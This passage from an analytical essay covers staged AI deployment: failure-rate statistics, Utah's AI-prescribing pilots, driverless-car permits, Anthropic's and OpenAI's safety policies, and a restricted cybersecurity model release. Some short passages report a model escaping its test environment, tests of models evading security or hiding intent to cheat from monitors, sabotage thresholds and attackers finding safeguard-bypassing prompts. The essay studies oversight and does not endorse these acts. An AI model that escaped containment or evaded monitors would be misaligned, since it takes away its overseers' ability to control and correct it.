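A sensible interleaving company would not add all four areas if doing so lost this much use. If it stopped after two, it would earn 4 × 10 + 40 × 16 = 680, which is much more than 420 but less than the 760 earned by the company that tested three areas before opening any. It could also make fewer changes by opening the best area after four weeks, testing the next two together in a new version while the first stays open, and then closing for four weeks to retest the first. It would then earn 8 × 10 + 36 × 19 = 764, about the same as the company that tested three areas first.

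The best order therefore depends on how long retesting takes. If it takes *r* weeks for each open area, adding three areas one at a time yields 864 − 57*r*. That beats the 760 from testing three areas first and opening them together as long as *r* is below about 1.8 weeks, a little under half the length of the original test. The plan with a single change yields 840 − 19*r*, which beats 760 as long as *r* is below about 4.2 weeks. Above that, opening the three areas together is best, provided that the company doesn't change the system afterward.

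## How much evidence a stage needs before the next one opens

That example assumes that four weeks of testing is enough to tell whether a use is safe. Whether that is enough depends on how many cases the company sees in that time and how rare the harm is.

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases, each independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

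*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

| Cases | 95% upper limit with no failures | 95% upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
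| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.016% |

The limit is the highest failure rate that still fits the data reasonably well. A system with no failures in 100 cases may fail far less than 3% of the time, but the developer can't yet tell it apart from one that fails at that rate.

The test can also reject good systems. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. A developer who expects to barely meet the target should therefore plan a larger test that permits a few failures.

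This calculation applies only to the conditions tested, unlike the rule behind certified safe sets. For example, a clean record for three-hour coding runs gives no limit for four-hour runs.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but AI systems often produce cases that are nearly copies of one another. If the coding company's 500 trial jobs come from 100 projects, five from each, a model that handles the first job in a project well will probably handle the other four well too. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the 500 jobs count as about 167 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 1.8%.

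Early users can also differ from later ones. If 490 of the 500 jobs came from professional programmers and 10 from students, the students' 10 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it slightly overestimates the rate for small samples.) The overall figure of 0.6% holds only while students account for 2% of jobs.

Some harms surface after the trial has ended. A security hole in generated code, for example, may cause no damage for months. If only half of all failures come to light during the trial, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, to 1.2% for 500 cases. The trial can't set an upper limit on the total failure rate if nobody knows what share of failures comes to light.

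No number of ordinary test cases can set a limit on the risk from attackers, because attackers search for the prompts that work. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 30,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. The developer therefore has to hire people to attack the model, and if they fail, that shows only that getting past the safeguards takes more effort than they put in.

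Repeated looks at the data are easier to correct for, but also easier to overlook. If a company restarts its count after each failure and opens the next stage at the first run of 100 clean cases, a system that fails 3% of the time will produce such a run after about 670 cases on average. The company will therefore eventually open the stage, however many failures it has seen. Restarting is fair if engineers have fixed the cause of the failure, but not if they have only patched the case that failed. Looking often in order to *stop* a trial doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it can only make opening the next stage less likely.

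### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and only for the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must consent in writing to any change to the proposal. The agreement includes a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement of the product.

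ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not handle severe acne.

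If the physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the upper limit on the rate of such prescriptions is 3%. This stage protects patients well, because a physician can stop a bad prescription, but it is too small to reveal rare errors. The results also depend on the physicians' judgement, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may accept a doubtful choice that they would not have made alone.

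Agreement with physicians is a less demanding measure than the absence of danger. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, about four disagreements in 100 patients would be normal, but four in 100 are also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9%. Most of the disagreements might be harmless differences of taste. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a clinical system ordinarily can't advance until it reaches a numerical agreement rate. If that benchmark were 95%, a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of passing on 100 patients.

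The second stage is the first test of the system prescribing alone. A clean record for 500 patients would lower the limit to 0.6%. If the 500 include the first 100, the system prescribes alone for only 400, and the limit is 0.75%. With daily review, a patient might use the wrong cream for a day or so before a physician notices. That delay is usually tolerable with acne treatments but would not be with a blood thinner. The reviewers see the same photographs of the face and structured answers as the system, so they would probably also miss an allergy that a patient left out. Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so if 500 patients sign up within a month, the stage could end before anyone knows whether the treatments helped.

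Weekly samples are good at detecting a general decline. If errors rose to 5% of prescriptions, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. But they miss most rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and physicians check one in ten, then about ten of every 10,000 prescriptions would be dangerous and the physicians would see about one of them. At this stage the state relies more on complaints, pharmacists and patients' follow-up reports than on the sample.

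In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot's first phase was originally to end after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 in each group of medications, and each group advances separately. If all 250 renewals in a group are clean, the upper limit on that group's error rate is 1.2%. Under the old rule, a group that supplied only 10 of the 250 could have advanced with almost no evidence about its own error rate. After the first phase, physicians check about 10% of renewals at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

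The Doctronic pilot has also tested who may stop a stage. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it will not be adequate for the later ones. The law firm Hooper Lundy noted that Doctronic's reported incidents had carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk", but because physicians were reviewing every renewal, this record reflects the combined performance of the physicians and the AI more than that of the AI alone.

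Utah may soon put the difference into law. A draft bill the state posted in November 2026 defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Only the first of Nolla's three stages includes meaningful review by that definition.

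Both pilots have charged patients from the start, while still expanding. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. The evidence therefore comes from patients with real complaints, which a laboratory test cannot supply. But every week in an early stage costs the company money because it has to pay a physician for each case.

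### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars have the longest record of staged permission for an AI system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which requires rides to be free in pilot programmes and lets the company charge in deployment.

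This is formally an expand-first order, because a company has to show that its cars can drive without a human before it can sell driverless rides. But the companies widened their limits in small steps and sold rides along the way. From June 2022, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, could charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, but only at night and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, over the objections of city officials.

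Within about a week, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but let it keep its permit for testing with a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

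Cruise's cars had by then driven about five million miles without a human at the wheel. With no earlier accident of this kind, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on its rate at about one in 1.7 million miles. Cruise later estimated that, without a software fix, a similar collision could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out even the higher of those rates would have taken 30 million miles without such a collision, six times as many as Cruise had driven. The mileage before the gate could not have revealed the fault, but a test that staged a collision and checked what the car did next might have.

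Waymo widened its service more slowly and kept its permits. In 2018 it received California's first permit for driverless testing. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and by April 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities. By the end of September 2025, its cars had covered about 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had been in about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same roads.

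That is strong evidence, but serious crashes are so rare that the percentage depends on a handful of them. If human drivers would have had 22 such crashes and Waymo's cars had two, the 95% range for the true reduction would run from about 67% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The calculation also pools miles from several cities and many software versions as if they were all driven by the same system.

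Deaths are harder to judge. Roughly 1.25 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, at the 95% level, that its rate is lower. A fleet with the average death rate would have about a 20% chance of driving 127 million miles without a death. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count of all fatal crashes would include this one.

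Good averages can also hide a fault in an uncommon situation. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, including after a software update meant to correct the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December. Encounters with school buses make up so little of the mileage that the fault hardly affected the injury figures.

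Minimum distances can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles for cars in each phase. If a car covered that distance without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would still be about one per 17,000 miles, which is little more than a year of driving for an average American. Meeting such a minimum therefore doesn't show that a system is good, though the requirement does screen out bad ones.

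### Designing a stage

The size of a stage should depend on the harm it is meant to rule out. Utah's office, for example, demands more evidence for uses where a wrong answer does more damage or is harder to undo. Suppose the coding company can accept a broken test suite in 1% of overnight runs but a deleted customer database in only one run in 10,000. At 200 runs a day, it needs two days to collect the 300 clean runs required for the first and five months to collect the 30,000 required for the second.

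When the company can't reach the larger number, it can add a safeguard and test it separately from the model. It could require a second system to approve every deletion, and plant 60 dangerous deletions to see whether that system blocks them. If it blocks all 60, the upper limit on its miss rate is 5%. If 500 clean runs also limit the model's own rate of dangerous deletions to 0.6%, the combined rate is at most about 0.03%, or three in 10,000. This still falls short of the target but takes hundreds of cases instead of thousands. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the second system doesn't tend to miss the same deletions the model gets wrong, and two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Utah could test its reviewing physicians similarly by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the daily review.

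A stage also needs a minimum duration, because it can reach its required number of runs before slow harms appear. The coding company might require both 300 runs and eight weeks, with a follow-up of every early run at the end. The users should resemble those in the next stage. If the next stage is for students, another thousand runs by professionals will add almost no useful evidence.

The company's written stopping rule should also cover what happens after a failure. Suppose the company plans to open the next stage after 300 clean runs, but one run fails and it decides to continue to 474, the number at which a single failure is still compatible with a 1% limit. Under either plan alone, a system with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing. Switching from the first plan to the second after a failure raises that chance to about 7.5%, and each further extension raises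 it again. A company that wants the option of a second attempt must allow for it in the original numbers. A severe failure should end the stage at once, whatever the count.

Whoever judges the result needs the original records and the power to refuse. The DMV said it suspended Cruise partly because the company had not disclosed that its car had dragged the pedestrian. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging. Utah's arrangement is better on this point because the state must approve the benchmarks, checks the key figures in the companies' monthly reports, and can have outside auditors validate Nolla's statistics. But the Medical Licensing Board, whose members know most about prescribing, can only advise. The coding company could give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't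 depend on the launch date, and have that person read every failed run and a random sample of those the engineers recorded as successes.

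## How AI developers' safety policies decide when limits may widen

California could suspend Cruise's permits, but AI developers mostly set their own conditions for widening limits and decide whether a model has met them. The largest developers publish these conditions in safety policies, which cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and leave ordinary product faults to other rules. The policies don't use the terms "expansion" and "exploitation", but they effectively set an order for the two by specifying what a company must finish before its next step and what it may do in the meantime.

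### Anthropic's if-then rules, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a set of conditional promises. If a model passed a *capability threshold*, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft (Anthropic, 2026). Each set of protections had a number, such as AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) or the stricter ASL-3, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

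The coding company might set such a threshold at the ability to hack into a well-defended bank. Rules of this kind restrict when the company may widen limits, but they let it make the assistant more useful below the threshold. It could tune the assistant, sell it to students and let it run overnight. If the assistant crossed the threshold, the company would have to stop until the safeguards were ready.

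Making a model more useful also moves it towards the threshold. For example, a model that gets better at repairing software usually also gets better at finding security flaws in it. Anthropic therefore had to keep checking how close its models were to the threshold as it improved them.

Anthropic's first policy built a buffer into its tests, which were supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in *effective compute*. This measure combines the computing power used in training with gains from more efficient methods. In one illustration in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, so a company that tested every three months, as Anthropic had promised to, would have had time to react.

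Like the Lipschitz rule, the buffer lets a developer use a test of one model to permit somewhat stronger ones, provided the developer knows how fast the danger can grow with scale. Anthropic did not know this. In the October 2024 entry of its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and instead called for an affirmative case, supported by rough forecasts, that a model was far enough from each threshold.

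In the same log, Anthropic admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests skipped basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but the weak tests make a model look further from the threshold than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low.

The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the full ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic was often unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, and in those cases it applied the safeguards anyway. This was the right choice, because a cautious rule widens limits only when there is good evidence that doing so is safe.

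But Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month. Version 2.2 of its policy, from 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards. The argument may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company didn't yet need to meet the standard.

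### What replaced the fixed conditions

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced most of this design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- help with new kinds, at the level of a world-leading specialist
- enough access and independence for a model to commit serious sabotage
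- the ability to automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams

For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more uses and to warn policymakers about the most likely routes to an attack. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to resist even well-funded teams that try to steal a model or bypass its safeguards. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

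Anthropic also removed its lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid. It says a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, which is essentially a safety case. Such an argument can cover how several safeguards work together, and a company can't meet the requirement by completing items that no longer help. The drawback is that no result automatically counts as a failure. If the coding company's list requires two-person approval for database deletions, everyone can see whether the company has built it. But the strength of its argument about deletions is a matter of opinion, and the people whose opinions have the most influence want to launch. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment looks like, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

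### Risk reports and outside review

The main new requirement is a *risk report*, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat, the report must describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and describe any departures from the practices in its last report.

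A report published only every few months can't be used to approve each new model, so Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those covered in its published analyses. For internal models, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company's finding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff may already have been using the model for some time before that finding. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must approve relevant development and deployment decisions, but outsiders learn of the reasoning afterwards.

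That officer and the chief executive also decide whether a risk report is good enough. Once both have approved it, the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the report. Since April 2026, the trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete text. They receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their verdict may come more than five weeks after the company's decision. Reviewers can embarrass Anthropic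 into changing course, but they can't stop the company from widening a model's limits. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board's, which would make the outside review much more useful.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Assessors on site can examine evidence before it reaches a finished report, but they may also become friendlier with the people whose work they judge. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

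### The dispute over the pause

In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then contain the catastrophic risk before continuing, for as long as its lead lasts. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must at least match. Anthropic makes no promise for the case in between, where rivals are close and some lack strong safety measures, but it says it would still strongly consider pausing. This case is plausible, since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

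The company's main reason is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. Suppose that criminals send 1,000 dangerous requests a month, half to a careful company whose safeguards miss 1% of them and half to a careless one whose safeguards miss 10%. Together the companies answer 55 dangerous requests (5 + 50). If the careful company withdraws its model and all its criminals move to the careless one, that company answers 100. The pause increases the number answered if more than a tenth of the careful company's criminals move.

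This reasoning works best for misuse of models that are about equally capable. If the careful company's new model is much stronger than anything its rival sells, criminals can't get the same help elsewhere, and a pause protects people. The reasoning also works badly for sabotage by a model inside the company that built it, because a pause doesn't move that risk to a competitor. For those risks, Anthropic has to rely on its other claim, that careful developers who stop would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research at the frontier. That claim may be true, but it is harder to check, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it.

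Anthropic gives further reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle how high it was, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And companies might be unable to achieve the highest level of security, which a report by the research organization RAND describes as "currently not possible".

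The unclear test results are a weak reason for giving up a firm gate. When a confidence interval includes the threshold, the certification rule keeps the setting closed, and Anthropic acted in much the same way under its old policy. The unclear results did undermine Anthropic's hope of persuading others, because it is hard to ask a government to act on evidence that the company itself calls ambiguous. The security problem is a more serious reason. Promising safeguards that no company can build amounts to promising to stop, and Anthropic was no longer willing to make that promise alone.

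In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected the change to upset people who had understood the policy as a binding promise. They have good reason to be upset. Anthropic's own summary of version 2.0 describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research. Two weeks later it published the version without the general commitment to pause, so critics can fairly say that it dropped the promise just as the promise was about to become difficult to keep.

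Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old form by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have been less honest. Both replies are reasonable. It is too strong to call the promise broken, because Anthropic withdrew it before its condition was met. By the company's own judgement, Claude Opus 4.6, the model it released that month, had not crossed the threshold. But a conditional promise is valuable only if it lasts until its condition is met, and anyone who relied on this one was relying on a commitment that Anthropic was able to withdraw and did.

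### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

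Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't rise. That condition is better than none, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some internal work because it couldn't rule this out, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, uncertainty was a reason not to go ahead.

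By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Astra was the first model to receive the Critical rating, and OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for its release. Critical, the framework's top threshold, therefore means that a model needs more protection, but it does not permanently bar release.

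OpenAI also decided in August to rewrite the framework, after a 2026 breach in which one of its models got out of its test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If computing power is scarce, OpenAI can't use that share for customers or research, so safeguards can slow the optimization of usefulness even when the framework allows it.

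In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* required a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the tests. OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large increase in danger.

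Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For instance, a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and outsiders test the most capable models. It also reviews the alarms its monitoring raised while staff were using the model. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

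Unlike a rule about public release, this sequence covers the damage a model can do inside the company well before any customer sees it, especially if the model has access to the code for its own successor. But the company still makes the decision internally, and the Safety Advisory Group is allowed but not required to check it at each stage.

OpenAI wants another gate earlier, before an advanced training run continues. It is working on a framework to set out what the safety documentation for such runs should contain. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Including incidents makes sense because a safety case written only from planned tests would leave out the failures that nobody thought to test for, which are the ones most likely to recur.

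### What other policies share, and what the law requires

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, which the company reviews before launching the model externally. The framework extends that review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Its approach to internal use is closer to OpenAI's staged reviews than to Anthropic's reports after the fact.

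In 2025, METR, an organization that tests advanced models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they have much in common. The shared elements include conditions for halting development when dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready, a schedule of tests during training and before and after deployment, and plans for updating the policy. The new version of Anthropic's policy still has the tests and updates, but its firm promises to halt now depend on what competitors do.

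California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for one, and New York's RAISE Act will require one from January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI address these rules in documents separate from their voluntary policies, so either company can change its voluntary policy without changing what it has told a regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, mainly covers models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight, so it is narrower in scope than the reviews OpenAI described in November.

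The table compares the two companies' rules. Its last column combines OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the stages it described in November.

| | Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a gate | A model reaches a capability threshold, or the company can't show that it is far enough below | A model crosses a threshold or is significantly more capable than those already analysed | A High or Critical rating, or a move from research to staff use to release |
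| What evidence opens it | Proof that the safeguards for that level are in place | A risk analysis that the company's leaders accept | A safety review of the model and its safeguards |
| Whether internal use is gated | Yes, but access controls and monitoring can replace the full tests | By internal approval; public analysis within 30 days of finding greater risk | Yes, by tests of behaviour and ease of monitoring |
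| What happens on failure | A pause in development and deployment | A promised delay in two situations, otherwise the leaders' decision | The company may stop training or withhold release |

### How close the policies come to expanding first

None of these policies follows the expand-first order. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their existing models while they test the next ones, and use the income to pay for the tests. They look mainly for a short list of catastrophic dangers and open the gate once the safeguards seem adequate, without mapping everything else the model could safely do. This order is interleaved and gated, and it is also goal-directed because the companies concentrate on models they want to use or sell.

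OpenAI's three stages come closer for a single model, with tests before staff use and further tests before release. Even here the two kinds of work overlap, because staff use the model for real tasks while the company watches how it behaves. This form of interleaving is sensible because the same runs yield both useful work and evidence, and the company can cut off staff access immediately.

Anthropic's original pause and OpenAI's rule for Critical models most resemble expanding first, because both can delay development as well as sales. A company that must build safeguards before making a model stronger can't postpone that work by calling the next version unfinished. Like the expand-first order, both rules give priority to safety work, but they are narrower because neither requires a company to test uses it doesn't intend to offer.

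A more basic difference between the formal algorithms and the policies is whether the safety standard can change. An experimenter who uses StageOpt fixes the safety threshold *h* before the first trial. Anthropic has revised one of its capability thresholds in three of the four updates since version 3.0, and its risk reports weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, so a more useful model may justify more risk. This is as if the coding company could lower *h* whenever overnight work proved especially profitable. The StageOpt theorem does not cover a search in which *h* can change in this way.

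Some revisions are improvements, because the first definition of a threshold is often vague. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research. A model doesn't cross it on grounds of acceleration if AI tools do much of the research but overall progress stays steady, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway growth. But the same threshold determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so a narrower definition also postpones those duties.

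A deployer can correct its thresholds without letting a launch date influence them. The coding company could add to its written rule that any change making a gate easier to pass applies only to models whose tests have not begun.

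## What restricted release and staff use revealed in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to everyone but too useful to leave unused. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, so it could help a bank's security team but also criminals trying to steal from the bank. In April the company gave it to about 50 organizations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The table shows how access changed over the rest of the year.

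| Date in 2026 | Who could use which model |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using the first version of Mythos |
| April | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and the partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both new models under US export controls |
| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
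| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 goes to the public, Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners |
| November | Versions 5.2 of both follow, with the same division |

Anthropic meant the restricted stage to give the owners of important software time to repair it before other companies had equally strong models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to the programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

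Glasswing therefore exploited the model's usefulness within narrow limits. The partners put the model to work on their own code within weeks. Separately, Anthropic worked with other testers at the same time to find out whether the public could safely have such a model. It also let some ordinary customers try Fable 5 before the launch. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand.

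### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

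Anthropic itself ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 (62%) were serious. If the unchecked ones are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. Anthropic published no comparable check of the partners' 10,000, so that figure may be too high.

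Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the open-source software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably missed some unannounced repairs. Still, the stage had shown that defenders had too few people to check and repair flaws, a shortage that better flaw-finding would not fix.

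The choice of partners also left out many organizations that could have used the tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the first 50 had included few organizations from power, water, healthcare and communications, and it added more of them in June. Those industries had spent two months without a tool that the largest technology companies were already using. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most of the 150 new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible, but it excludes small organizations almost by definition. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need such tools, and about 200 organizations were due to have them after the June expansion, at most one in a thousand.

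### The evidence for a public release

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards it had "yet to develop", and one week later it released Fable 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Mythos 5 has no such block on cybersecurity, and only the Glasswing partners received it. Anthropic could let far more people use the model because it restricted what most of them could do with it.

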